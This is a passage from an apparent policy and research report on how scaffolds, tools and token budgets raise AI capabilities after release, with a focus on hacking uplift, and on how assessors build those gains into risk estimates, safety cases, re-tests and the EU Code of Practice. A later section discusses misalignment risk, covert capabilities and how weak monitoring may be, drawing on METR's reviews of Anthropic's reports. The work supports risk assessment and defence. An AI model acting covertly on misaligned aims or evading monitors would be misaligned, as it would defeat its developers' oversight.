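A gain can be very high simply because more training compute barely helps on a particular test. For the cleaned scientific papers combined with majority voting, the fixed-rate assumption gives a gain of 1.2 million on one mathematics benchmark and 6 on another. Davidson and colleagues considered some of these results implausible.

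The measure is least useful for agent scaffolds. If a bare model can't do a task at all, no amount of training compute will let it match the agent, so $C'$ doesn't exist. Davidson and colleagues suggest comparing two agents instead, but found little data for this comparison.

We also can't safely multiply gains from separate techniques. Multiplying Toolformer's gain of 20 by the answer-picking model's 26 would give 520, but the two gains come from different tests. The survey's authors also suspect diminishing returns when several techniques target the same task.

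The survey is now mainly of historical interest because its models predate reasoning training. Asking a model to think step by step was an enhancement in 2023, but developers now train frontier models to do this before release. One of the survey's highest figures, over 3,900, is for training a model to follow instructions, which is also now standard. A release assessment already includes these gains, so adding the survey's typical factor to a 2026 model's score would count some of them twice. New estimates are hard for outsiders to produce because most developers no longer publish how much compute they use.

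### Converting a gain into months

The time horizon offers a scale that doesn't require knowing the training compute. If an enhancement raises a model's horizon from $H_0$ to $H_1$, and the horizon of the best models doubles every $D$ months, the gain is worth

$$D\log_2\frac{H_1}{H_0}\text{ months of progress.}$$

In AISI's hacking tests, a larger token budget raised the frontier 80% horizon from about 2 hours to 14 hours, which is a factor of 7, or 2.8 doublings. In February 2026, AISI estimated that this horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, so the larger budget raised it as much as about 13 months of progress at that rate. Leaving out any single model changes the doubling time to between 4.1 and 5.0 months, and the 13-month estimate to between 11.5 and 14 months.

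The choice of trend matters much more. The table converts the same rise using five estimates. The two estimates given in days come from The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* and cover models from the past year. The METR estimate comes from *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) and covers mainly software tasks.

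| Trend | Doubling time | Value of a rise from 2 to 14 hours |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, November 2025 estimate | 8 months | 22 months |
| AISI, February 2026 estimate | 4.7 months | 13 months |
| METR, November 2026 estimate | 3.6 months | 10 months |
| AISI, past year's models at 2.5 million tokens | 67–91 days | 6–8 months |
| AISI, past year's models at 50 million tokens | 40–50 days | 4–5 months |

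A faster trend reduces the number of months because new models reach the same improvement sooner. The gain is still sevenfold, and an attacker benefits from all of it. An assessor should therefore report the two horizons and the doubling time along with the number of months.

The doubling time depends on the token budget because newer models make better use of extra tokens, so a low limit hides more of their ability. An assessor who wants to know how far a larger budget puts today's model ahead of the standard test needs the trend at 2.5 million tokens, which can be used to estimate how long it will take for a new model to reach 14 hours on that small budget. The trend at 50 million tokens is useful for estimating how much older a model could be and still reach 2 hours on the large budget.

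The same conversion works for other studies if their horizons and trends come from similar tests. Lyptus Research, a safety research company, estimated that horizons on hacking tasks had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. A summary of the study, *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, reports that GPT-5.3 Codex's 50% horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when the researchers reran its failed tasks with 10 million tokens instead of 2 million. That is 1.8 doublings, or about 10 months of progress at the estimated rate. But rerunning only the failed tasks also gave the model a second chance at each, so the larger budget may not account for the whole rise.

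Months can't replace every other measure. Measuring a time horizon requires tasks of many lengths, and testers must know how long each would take a skilled person. There is no obvious equivalent for a set of exam questions or protein designs.

### Early attempts to forecast the gains

A survey of existing techniques shows how much they add today, but forecasting requires the rate at which they improve. Suppose the best techniques available at a model's release improve it as much as multiplying its training compute by 5 would, and two years later the best techniques improve the same model as much as multiplying it by 15 would. If the release assessment used the best techniques then available, the further gain over those two years is equivalent to a factor of 3 in training compute.

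Eli and Joel tried to estimate this rate as part of work by SaferAI, which develops quantitative risk assessments for frontier models. They argued that assessments of open or stolen models should account for later enhancements, because a system built on a fixed model becomes more capable as people add to it. They extended the 2023 survey to produce what they called "very rough estimates" of the trend. Many of their inputs were guesses, and they had to assume an "average task" that they admitted was poorly defined. They concluded that existing data was insufficient and called for experiments on how well enhancements combine and how much they improve performance on tests of dangerous capabilities.

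Pimpale and colleagues forecast benchmark scores directly instead of using compute-equivalent gains. They first fitted a straight line to predict the best models' Elo ratings from their release dates. The ratings come from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers. They then used the S-shaped function above to convert the predicted ratings into benchmark scores.

They made one forecast for low elicitation and another for high. The low forecast used 17 models in a simple scaffold with three tools and a limit of 50 messages and 2 million tokens. The high forecast also included the best public results. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores of 33% and 62.2% on SWE-bench Verified, mentioned earlier, come from these two kinds of set-up.

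| Benchmark | Low elicitation, January 2026 | High elicitation, January 2026 | Date of reaching 90%, low elicitation | Date of reaching 90%, high elicitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | January 2028 | March 2026 |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | June 2027 | December 2026 |

The dates also give the value of elicitation in months. With better scaffolds and prompts, models would reach a score of 90% 22 months sooner on SWE-bench Verified and 6 months sooner on Cybench, the set of hacking challenges. Pimpale and colleagues think the Cybench gap was smaller because people had put far less effort into improving scores on it. If so, the 6-month gap is a poor guide to how much a determined attacker could gain.

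The low forecast for SWE-bench Verified was much too cautious. Claude 4 Opus, released in May 2025, scored 67.6% in the minimal mini-SWE-agent scaffold, 14 points above the forecast and eight months before its target date. The high forecast was somewhat too optimistic. Anthropic reported 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, though the forecast's wide uncertainty allowed for a result like this.

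The forecast gap between low and high elicitation was 33 points, but a more complex scaffold added only 5.6 points for Claude 4 Opus. Mini-SWE-agent may be a better scaffold than the one used for the low forecast, which would explain some of the difference. Training probably explains more of it, because models trained to reason can do some of what scaffolds once did. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their method did not account for such models.

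Even if accurate, these forecasts would not directly measure headroom, because both curves describe the newest models at each date rather than a single model after its release.

### METR's six-month upper bound

An assessor who needs a cautious limit can start from the upper end of a trend instead of its centre. METR did this in its November 2025 report on OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, when it assessed whether OpenAI's models could become capable enough within six months to speed up AI research more than tenfold, or to survive on their own outside human control. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a 50% time horizon of about 2 hours 42 minutes on METR's software tasks, with a plausible range from 75 minutes to nearly 6 hours.

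1. Resample the test results many times. Each sample $i$ gives a possible current horizon $H_i$ and a possible doubling time $D_i$ for OpenAI's models.
2. Move the starting point back 60 days, in case OpenAI had a similar model in internal use before the release.
3. Extend each sample's trend to a future date $t$ days after the release:

$$H_i(t)=H_i\cdot2^{(t+60)/D_i},$$

   with $D_i$ in days.

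4. At each date, take the horizon that 97.5% of the samples fall below.

The result was 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026, or 2.3 doublings above the measured horizon. METR thought that most reasonable versions of the calculation would give under 20 hours, and considered even 20 hours too low to pose either danger. It added that agents usually do worse on messy real work than on its tasks.

The bound seems to have held. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists early-2026 horizons of about 5.9 hours for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The GPT-5.2 figure is the fairer test because METR projected only OpenAI's progress.

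Forecasts from the centre of the trend have done worse. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR researcher wrote that forecasts made in January 2026 seemed much too conservative a month later. The trend up to 2025 implied a 50% horizon of somewhat under 20 hours by the end of 2026, but Kinniment and colleagues reported up to 27 hours in November, on a newer set of tasks.

METR's projection covers the models that OpenAI might develop next, not what others might do with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It can serve as an upper limit for the released model only if scaffolds and tools improve that model more slowly than OpenAI improves its models, which isn't guaranteed. In AISI's hacking tests, the larger token budget alone added 2.8 doublings, more than the 2.3 in METR's projection. METR had less reason to worry about the budget, because it allowed 32 million tokens per attempt and saw only modest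 benefits beyond 5 million.

For scaffolds, METR relied partly on its own tests and partly on an assurance from OpenAI. In preliminary tests, the model had a time horizon of less than an hour in Codex, well below the result in METR's own scaffold, although the tasks were not identical. OpenAI said it had shared with METR any technique or internal tool known to improve performance drastically. METR did not verify this assurance, which could not cover techniques invented later.

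### Why new scaffolds are harder to predict than larger budgets

A token budget is a single number that testers can raise while keeping the model and scaffold fixed. They can measure the score at several budgets, extend the curve, and check the forecast with a larger run. Scaffolds have no equivalent scale. Past designs don't form a sequence of equal steps, and testers can't run a design that nobody has thought of.

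Three experiments come close to re-testing an unchanged model, but their results are too few and too different to give a monthly rate. METR's year of work on GPT-4 multiplied the odds of success by about 1.4, and the automated search for a better GPT-5.4 scaffold multiplied them by 1.5 about a month after release. But 35 successive releases of Qwen Code brought no significant improvement.

The effect of a known scaffold is also hard to predict for a new model or task. Starace registered four predictions before comparing scaffolds on GAIA, and only one clearly held: that some model would show a gap of at least 10 points. Another prediction was that writing a full plan first would help on tasks that involved reading files, but it did not give the expected advantage.

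Davidson and colleagues suggest that taking a majority vote among answers may be a one-time gain, because there may not be a much better way to choose an answer. They see more room for progress in tools, agent designs and training data.

Budget forecasts can also fail, especially when testers apply one model's curve to the next model. A forecast based on models from before November 2025 would have missed the change AISI found in hacking tests, where newer models make productive use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger.

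Automated search could make part of the scaffold problem more like the budget problem. A developer could let an agent redesign the scaffold, record how much the search has cost at each point, and plot the best score on held-back tasks against that cost. If the score is still rising when the search budget is spent, the developer has evidence that others could reach higher scores by spending more. The curve would cover only the kinds of design the search can reach, so a new tool or a different approach could still score higher.

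## Building the expected gain into a risk estimate

An assessor needs more than a test score to estimate how much harm a model will cause, because the harm also depends on how many people misuse the model, how often they try and how badly each successful attempt hurts the victims. Quantitative risk models combine these factors, and an assessor can use them to estimate how much a later gain in capability would add to the risk.

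### From a test score to an expected loss

SaferAI's method is the most detailed attempt so far to connect benchmark scores to losses. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, estimate the annual loss from one kind of attack as

$$R=N\times A\times P\times L,$$

where $N$ is the number of actors who attempt it, $A$ is how many attempts each makes in a year, $P$ is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and $L$ is the loss from a success. They estimate each factor for attackers who use little or no AI, mainly from historical records, and then for attackers who use a model of a given ability.

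Murray and colleagues use experts' judgments to estimate how harm depends on a model's ability. They rank a benchmark's tasks by difficulty and ask the experts to suppose that a particular task is the hardest one a model can reliably solve, meaning more than nine times out of ten. The experts then estimate how likely a criminal group with full access to that model would be to develop a certain kind of malware. They do this for about five tasks of increasing difficulty, discuss their answers and revise them. Connecting the answers gives a curve that relates benchmark performance to each factor. A simulation then draws many values from the experts' ranges to produce a distribution for the total loss.

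The curves extend to abilities that current models lack, so an assessor can enter a higher score than the one measured at release, although none of the method's six steps estimates how far performance will rise after the test. The assessor should use the higher score for all four factors, because a better scaffold may make each attempt more likely to succeed, let a group attack more often, help it go after richer victims, or attract people who previously lacked the skill.

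The assessor also needs to know what the experts assumed. An expert who pictures a criminal group with full access to a model may already imagine the group adding a debugger and retrying failed attacks. If so, also raising the score would count the same gain twice. The assessor can avoid this by asking the experts to assume only the scaffold and tools from the release test.

In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) applied the method to nine cyberattack scenarios. In seven of them, the best AI systems of the time increased the estimated loss. The estimate rose significantly further when the researchers assumed a model that could reliably do every task in their two benchmarks. Nine security experts made estimates for one of the scenarios, and they disagreed more as the benchmark tasks got harder. The researchers also used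 language models as simulated experts. The simulated experts' estimates of the increase in the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage were often smaller than the human experts' estimates, and the difference grew with task difficulty.

Both patterns make it harder to allow for headroom, because doing so moves the estimate towards the harder tasks, where human experts disagree most and simulated experts' estimates may be too low. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions, and that advice applies even more strongly to figures that also include a forecast of later gains.

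### A worked example

Suppose that a model solves 30% of the tasks in a developer's hacking test at release, and that the capability threshold is 50%. (All the inputs to this example are hypothetical.) The calculation is easiest in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds, because the S-shaped curve in the previous section becomes a straight line on that scale. The gap to the threshold is

$$\ln\frac{0.5}{0.5}-\ln\frac{0.3}{0.7}\approx 0.85.$$

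The developer expects better scaffolds, better tools and larger token budgets to add 0.5 within a year, which would bring the score to 41%. Scaffold work alone added a little under 0.4 in METR's year of experiments with GPT-4, and about the same in the automated search on GPT-5.4, so 0.5 is a plausible figure for all three sources together. The developer treats the gain as normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.4. The chance that the model crosses the threshold during the year is then

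$$1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{0.85-0.5}{0.4}\right)\approx 19\%,$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a normal distribution that lies less than $z$ standard deviations above its mean.

If the standard deviation is 0.8, the chance of crossing the threshold is 33%, although the expected gain hasn't changed. More uncertainty increases the risk here because the expected gain is below the threshold, so only a larger-than-expected gain would cross it.

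Now suppose that attackers make 20 attempts a year with the model and that each success costs the victims $5 million. Attempts succeed 2% of the time if the model stays below the threshold and 10% of the time if it crosses. If $q$ is the chance of crossing, the expected loss in millions of dollars is

$$20\times5\times\left[0.02(1-q)+0.10q\right]=2+8q.$$

| Mean gain | Standard deviation | Chance of crossing | Expected annual loss |
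|---|---|---|---|
| No gain | – | 0% | $2.0 million |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 19% | $3.5 million |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 33% | $4.7 million |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 9% | $2.7 million |
| 0.7 | 0.4 | 36% | $4.9 million |

An assessor who ignored headroom would report the first row. The last two rows show how much the chance depends on the mean, which nobody can currently estimate to within 0.2. The release score is also uncertain. With 100 test tasks, a 30% score has a standard error of about 0.22 in log-odds, and including it raises the chance in the second row from 19% to 22%.

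The loss figures are simplified in ways that partly offset each other. They assume that attackers have the improvement from their first attempt of the year. If crossings came halfway through the year on average, the expected loss at a 19% chance of crossing would be about $2.8 million. But a better scaffold might also double the number of attempts, which would raise the expected loss to nearly $5.5 million for a model that had the improvement all year. The expected loss of $3.5 million is also an average over two outcomes, with an expected loss of $2 million without a crossing and $10 million with one. A developer that cares mainly about avoiding the worse outcome should look at the chance of crossing instead.

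### When an attack takes several steps

The example treats an attack as a single event, but most serious attacks require several steps to succeed in turn. Suppose there are five, and each has a 50% chance. The whole attack then succeeds about 3% of the time. If a new tool raises each step to 70%, the whole attack succeeds 17% of the time:

$$0.5^5\approx0.03,\qquad 0.7^5\approx0.17.$$

The rise from 50% to 70% is 0.85 in log-odds, the same as the gap in the worked example, and it makes the attack more than five times as likely to succeed. Even the expected gain of 0.5, applied to every step, would triple the chance of success from 3% to 9%. If the tool helped with only one step, the chance would rise only to 4%.

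The assessor therefore has to apply a gain at the level where it was measured. If testers found a gain of 0.85 on short tasks that resemble single steps, applying it to each step raises the overall estimate from 3% to 17%. If they found it on complete attacks, the assessor should apply it once to the overall estimate, which raises it to only 7%.

One tool can improve several steps because the model uses the same agent loop in each. In a network attack, a scaffold that keeps reliable notes can help the agent map the network, reuse a password it found earlier and remember which machines it has already entered. Better error handling or a larger token budget would help wherever the agent runs commands. A debugger is more specialised and might help only with finding and exploiting software flaws.

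Assuming that the steps of an attack improve independently can greatly understate the chance of a large increase in risk. Suppose an attack requires five steps, and each step's success rate has a 20% chance of rising from 50% to 70% within a year. The average chance of a successful attack is 4.6% if the improvements are independent and 5.9% if a single tool causes all of them. The chance that all five steps improve, raising the attack's success rate to 17%, differs much more. It is 1 in 5 with the single tool and about 1 in 3,000 with independent improvements.

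*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025), a companion to SaferAI's method, lists Bayesian networks and copulas as two standard ways to represent such connections. A Bayesian network is a diagram of which factors influence which others, with probabilities attached. A copula is a function that describes how strongly several uncertain quantities move together. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop paper, describes another group's use of a Bayesian network to set risk thresholds. For headroom, a simpler method may be enough. Because SaferAI's experts tie each factor to a benchmark, an assessor can draw one random gain, add it to the benchmark score, and read each factor's value off its curve. The steps then improve together in each simulated year. With two benchmarks, the assessor would need to draw related gains for both.

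Some steps may not improve at all, such as those that need a person to collect the money or get into a building. If one such step stays at 50% while the other four rise to 70%, the overall success rate is 12%, compared with 17% if all five rise to 70%. In that case, better scaffolds and tools cannot raise the overall rate above 50%, the success rate of the human step.

More detailed models are not always more accurate. Murray and colleagues point out that dividing an attack into smaller steps forces the modeller to choose particular routes and miss others that an expert judging the whole attack might have considered. They also avoid modelling steps whose outcome would send the attacker down a different route. A new tool may open such a route, for example by letting an attacker find a new flaw instead of tricking an employee into giving up a password.

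### An inability argument without a number

A developer can also argue for a model's safety without estimating a loss. Operators of dangerous systems often have to write a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system is safe for a particular use. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the practice in 1965. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), developers in such industries maintain the safety case from the start of development until the system goes out of service.

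*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl et al., 2024) shows how a developer could argue that a model can't add unacceptably to cyber risk. In its main example, the developer claims that the model can't help a "technical non-expert" find or exploit flaws in critical infrastructure as well as a "cybersecurity apprentice" could. The developer then has to show that capture-the-flag exercises are a good substitute for this work, that the model scores below the apprentice, and that the testers drew out its abilities as fully as the actor requires. For the most demanding actors, this means improving the prompts and scaffold until further work brings little benefit, and watching public leaderboards for new techniques.

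Goemans, Buhl and colleagues also list "defeaters", ways the argument could fail, and two of these concern headroom. Some people who improve a model have reasons to keep the improvement secret, and a state may have private data that would make fine-tuning work better for it than for the testers. For both, they suggest "sufficiently conservative capability thresholds". This amounts to a safety margin, but the template gives no method for choosing its size.

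They avoided numerical risk thresholds because they thought tying test results to a number would imply more precision than anyone could yet achieve. Murray and colleagues acknowledge large uncertainty in their own estimates but argue that publishing numbers lets experts see exactly where they disagree.

The worked example partly supports both views. Lowering the mean gain by 0.2 reduced the chance of crossing the threshold from 19% to 9%, and raising it by 0.2 increased the chance to 36%, so a developer shouldn't present any of these figures as a measurement. But a developer that calls its threshold "conservative" also relies on a belief about the size of future gains. Writing that belief down as a mean and a standard deviation lets a reviewer challenge it. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues suggest further research on attaching probabilities to the claims in a safety case.

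### Fixed margins and probability distributions

The simplest safety margin is a fixed rule to act some distance below the threshold. Davidson and colleagues call this a "safety buffer", with protective measures starting at a lower level of capability than the one currently considered hazardous. In the worked example, the developer can derive the rule from the distribution. To keep the chance of crossing below 5%, the gap has to be at least

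$$0.5+1.645\times0.4\approx1.16,$$

so the developer has to act at a score of about 24%. The model that scored 30% would already need stronger safeguards, even though it has an 81% chance of staying below the threshold all year. That is the cost of the margin, and a developer may reasonably object to it if the safeguards are expensive or inconvenient for legitimate users.

A fixed rule is easy for outsiders to check, and a developer can't weaken it by revising its forecast after seeing the score. But the right distance below the threshold depends on the uncertainty. If the standard deviation is really 0.8, acting at 24% leaves a 21% chance of crossing the threshold, and the developer would have to act at about 14% to keep the chance below 5%. The protection from a margin in percentage points also varies with the threshold. Ten points below a threshold of 50% is a distance of 0.41 in log-odds,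 while ten points below 90% is 0.81, about twice as much protection.

A distribution can reflect differences between models, actors and periods. If the developer tests again after six months, the distribution needs to cover only six months of gains. If gains accumulate steadily and independently, the mean for half a year is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.28. The chance of crossing the threshold before the second test is then about 2%, compared with 19% over the full year. The model may still cross later in the year, but the developer would have a newer score to base its decision on.

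The main argument against using a distribution is that its inputs are largely judgement. Murray and colleagues checked some of their estimates of the risk when AI isn't used. They secretly changed three of twelve probabilities before showing them to a security expert, who objected to all three changes. Nobody has comparable experience with next year's scaffolds, so an expert might not notice an altered forecast of their effect.

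A normal distribution can also make very large gains look impossible. When Google's researchers gave GPT-4 Turbo the Naptime tools, its score on Meta's test rose from 0.02 to 0.71, a gain of 4.8 in log-odds. That is more than ten standard deviations above the mean in the worked example. Much of that gain was already available at the time of Meta's test, because the test gave the model so little to work with. The developer should therefore confirm that its release test used a capable scaffold before relying on a distribution of later gains, which does not account for gains already available at release.

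### Stress scenarios

A stress scenario replaces the distribution with a specific question, such as what would happen if attackers improved this model as much as researchers improved another. For example, Wei and colleagues used eight hours of computing to raise an agent's score on high-school hacking tasks from 0.58 to above 0.81, a gain of 1.13 in log-odds. Adding that gain to the release score in the worked example gives 57%, well above the threshold.

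But most of that gain came from repeated attempts. If the developer's 30% already counts success in any of ten attempts, only the gain from rewriting the instructions remains. That gain was 0.11, which would bring the model to 32%. The same study therefore implies either that the model crosses the threshold or that its score barely changes, depending on what the release test included. Wei and colleagues note that OpenAI allowed 12 attempts per task in its report on o3 and o4-mini, and Anthropic allowed 30 in its report on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In those reports, neither company explored the study's other four methods of improvement.

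Stress scenarios are easier to discuss than a standard deviation, and a developer can often run them as experiments. An assessor using SaferAI's cyber models could take their benchmark limit, an AI that reliably solves every task, as a severe case. But a scenario comes with no probability, so it can't show whether the developer should pay for protection against it. A developer that wants to release a model can also choose mild scenarios, and even an honest developer will tend to choose improvements that somebody has already demonstrated.

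### A reserve for combinations nobody modelled

Distributions and scenarios usually start from known techniques, considered one or two at a time. In one of Glazunov and Brand's hacking tests, adding only tools raised the score from 0.26 to 0.32, as did allowing only repeated attempts, while doing both raised it to 0.55. An assessor with only the separate results might have added the two gains in log-odds and predicted a combined gain of 0.58, but the actual gain was 1.25. In the worked example, the predicted gain would raise the model from 30% to 43%, and the actual gain would raise it to 60%.

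Combining improvements can also yield less than expected. Davidson and colleagues review AlphaCode, a programming system whose developers added six intended improvements one after another. The share of problems solved rose from 6.7% to 12.2%, a gain of 0.66 in log-odds, but most of the gain came from two of the additions, and three slightly lowered the score. Anyone forecasting the effect of dozens of tools can't test every combination, and no reliable rule exists for predicting which ones will matter.

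An explicit reserve puts a number on this ignorance. Let $r$ be the chance that some combination outside the model takes the system over the threshold. The total chance of crossing is then

$$r+(1-r)q.$$

With $r$ at 5%, the chance in the worked example rises from 19% to 23%. The reserve also uses up part of the developer's risk tolerance. If the developer accepts a 5% chance of crossing and sets $r$ at 2%, it has to act at a score of 22% instead of 24%. If it sets $r$ at 5%, no margin is large enough, at least if the reserve is no smaller for weaker models. The developer would then need safeguards, or a way to withdraw the model, regardless of the score.

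One objection to the reserve is that its size is arbitrary. A developer could base it on past surprises by recording its forecast range for each model and counting how often later results exceeded that range. But these records will be short for some years. Even if none of 20 models had produced a surprise, the true rate could still be as high as 14% at the 95% confidence level. A reserve may also make the risk estimate seem more complete than it is, because it adds an allowance for unknown combinations without helping anyone find them.

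The 2024 template deals with a similar problem, entirely new kinds of attack, without using a number. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues ask for evidence that the developer will monitor for such attacks, revise the safety case if any appear, and take the model offline in an emergency. They acknowledge that harm could come faster than the response, that a developer has strong incentives not to withdraw a product, and that copies of an open-weight model stay in use. An explicit reserve is most useful in these cases, because it makes the developer count the risk before deciding whether to release the model.

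The four methods work better together than separately. A developer could model ordinary gains with a distribution, use it to set a fixed margin in advance, run one or two severe scenarios to check whether the distribution's tail is too thin, and add a reserve that the developer has to justify to a reviewer. In the worked example, every version of this combination would lead to stronger safeguards at 30%, so the developer wouldn't need to settle the exact size of the reserve.

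### A low-risk finding that rests on limited ability

The same questions arise when the feared actor is the model itself. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) considers whether the company's models could cause a catastrophe through misalignment, that is, by pursuing aims their developer did not intend. The argument for low risk starts with the claim that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to do serious harm without anyone noticing. It also makes claims about how likely the models are to be misaligned and whether Anthropic's safeguards would limit the harm.

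In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR's Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as their best guess, that the risk was low in July. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and much less on the safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Their review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither.

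A finding of low risk that rests mainly on a model's limited ability is more exposed to headroom than one with several independent supports. Suppose that a catastrophe requires a model to be misaligned, to be able to cause one, and to get past the safeguards, and that the risk is the product of these three probabilities. If a reviewer trusts only the evidence on ability, and puts the chance that the model is capable enough at 2%, the risk could be as high as 2%. A better scaffold that raised that chance to 10% would raise this upper limit to 10%. If the reviewer also had good evidence that the safeguards would stop 99% of attempts to cause a catastrophe, the same scaffold would raise the limit from 0.02% to only 0.1%. These figures are illustrative and do not come from METR or Anthropic.

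An earlier METR review relied partly on experience after release. In March, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6's misaligned actions was "very low but not negligible". METR added that it would have been less confident if the model hadn't been public for weeks without major incidents or dramatic new demonstrations of capability. The absence of new demonstrations is evidence about headroom, because thousands of outsiders had been free to build scaffolds for the model. But a few weeks are weak evidence about a whole year. In the worked example, if a crossing were equally likely in any week and someone would always notice it, eight quiet weeks would lower the chance of a crossing by the end of the year only from 19% to 17%.

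The evidence that ability is limited has also become weaker as models have improved. In June, METR found that its hardest software tasks could not set an upper bound on Claude Mythos 5's capabilities, and said it would need more hard tasks to set one by testing alone. It did observe that the model sometimes misread subtle instructions and, on an open-ended research task, chose poor measures of success to focus on. A scaffold that had a second copy of the model check the instructions and the plan might correct some of these mistakes, so they are uncertain evidence of what the model will be unable to do in a year.

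A warning threshold is useful only if the developer notices in time that a model has crossed it. METR had much more access to Anthropic's internal data for its November review of the separate risk from automated research, but that review still left open whether the July models had crossed their threshold.

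## When to repeat the assessment, and who should do it

A finding that a model is too limited to be dangerous holds only while its assumptions about scaffolds, tools and budgets hold. Redwood Research argues for periodic re-tests on this basis, but developers can't repeat a full assessment for every new agent framework. The European Union's Code of Practice, in the text published as Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, treats 20 business days as an appropriate period for most evaluations. A developer can instead run a small test often and repeat the full assessment when the small test's results justify it.

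### Keeping an assessment current

1. Record the assumptions. For each claim that the model can't do something, the developer writes down the actor, the scaffold and its version, the tools, the token budget and the price of tokens. It also writes down what would overturn the claim, such as a public scaffold that solves 40% of the hacking tasks.

2. Watch for a breach. Goemans and colleagues suggest following agent leaderboards, code repositories, research papers and social media, and joining platforms that share threat intelligence. A developer that hosts its own model has another source. An agent's requests to the model normally include a description of each tool, so new tools appear in the developer's own traffic, although privacy agreements may limit what it can read.

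3. Run a cheap re-test. The testers run the same model version in the new set-up and again in the old one, on tasks that nobody used for tuning. They decide beforehand what score will count as an alert.

4. Confirm any alert on fresh tasks, in case it was due to chance.

5. Escalate. If the second test also reaches the alert level, the developer repeats the full assessment for the risks affected. Meanwhile, it can hold back a new tool of its own or restrict access to the model.

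6. Update the record, including after a negative result. A log of false alarms and missed gains will help the developer choose better alert levels.

Suppose a model solves 30% of a developer's hacking tasks at release, and the capability threshold is 50%. The developer runs a new set of 50 tasks every month and treats 20 or more successes (40%) as an alert. If nothing has changed, chance alone produces an alert about 8% of the time, and the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is roughly 65%. If a new scaffold has raised the true success rate to 50%, each monthly test has about a 6% chance of missing the gain.

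Requiring a second alert on another 50 tasks cuts the yearly chance of a false alarm to about 8%. It also raises the chance of missing the gain in a given month to about 12%, but this is usually acceptable because the next month's test will probably catch it. Fifty attempts cost about $500, at the average of about $10 each in AISI's hacking tests. Finding enough unused tasks is harder than paying for the attempts.

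### Choosing trigger points

A trigger point is a condition set in advance that requires a new evaluation. The table lists five that a developer could use.

| Trigger point | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| A set time since the last test | Nothing important has changed, as with the 35 releases of Qwen Code that brought no significant gain | Gains that appear soon after a test, such as the improved GPT-5.4 scaffold found about a month after the model's release |
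| A new public scaffold with a leading score | The lead comes from chance, a newer model or leaked answers | Private scaffolds, such as the framework that a Chinese state-sponsored group built around Claude Code |
| A new tool or interface | The tool does what a command line already did | Tools that outsiders connect privately, or that help only in combination |
| A fall in token prices | Extra tokens do little on the task | Attackers with more money than the developer assumed, or scaffolds that achieve more with the same tokens |
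| An incident or near miss | The attacker would have succeeded without the model | Attacks that nobody detects or traces to the model |

Repeating the assessment after a set time works even when nobody has noticed a change, so it is a good backstop for the other triggers. An incident is the strongest evidence that a new assessment is needed, but it may come too late. An incident can justify going straight to a full assessment, while a new scaffold or a price cut usually calls for only the cheap test.

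The price trigger is easy to calculate. If an attacker can spend $10 per attempt and a million tokens cost $1, the test should allow 10 million tokens. If the price falls to 25 cents, the same attacker can afford 40 million. In the earlier hypothetical, where each doubling added 6 points, those two doublings would add 12 points without any new technique. A developer that wants to catch a 6-point gain should re-test whenever the price halves.

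### The EU Code of Practice

The Code is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories, but not Meta. It notes that xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. That chapter applies only to providers of the most advanced models, which its chairs expected to be about 5 to 15 companies.

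The chapter covers models rather than systems people build on them. But signatories recognise that a model's assessment should include, as far as they can reasonably foresee, the system architecture, other software that may incorporate the model, and the computing resources available when it runs. The Code therefore covers scaffolds and token budgets through the model provider's duties.

The Code requires elicitation to match the model's expected use. This includes use with scaffolds and tools already in use with similar models, if the provider knows of them and can't rule out a similar use of its own model. A provider therefore can't ignore a popular scaffold just because people have so far used it only with a rival's model.

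For scaffolds that don't exist yet, the Code relies on a safety margin. When setting it, providers must take into account possible capability improvements after the assessment, under-elicitation, and how accurate similar assessments have been. The Code specifies no minimum size or formula, so two providers could comply with very different margins.

The Code's procedure for continuing assessment resembles the one above. Providers run "lighter-touch" evaluations at trigger points that they choose and justify. They may base the trigger points on time, training compute, development stage, user access, inference compute or affordances, which include the model's access to tools. The results can lead to a broader evaluation or a full assessment, which can reuse any earlier work that is still valid.

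Providers also monitor the model after release. The Code suggests methods such as public leaderboards, bug bounties, and watching software repositories and forums for patterns of use. Unless the model is no riskier than one already assessed, providers must also give enough independent evaluators free access to its most capable version and to the version with the fewest safeguards. They can't retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and they normally can't delay publication of findings by more than 30 business days. This access helps reveal how much more capability scaffolds could add, because outsiders can try ones the provider hasn't thought of, without refusals getting in the way.

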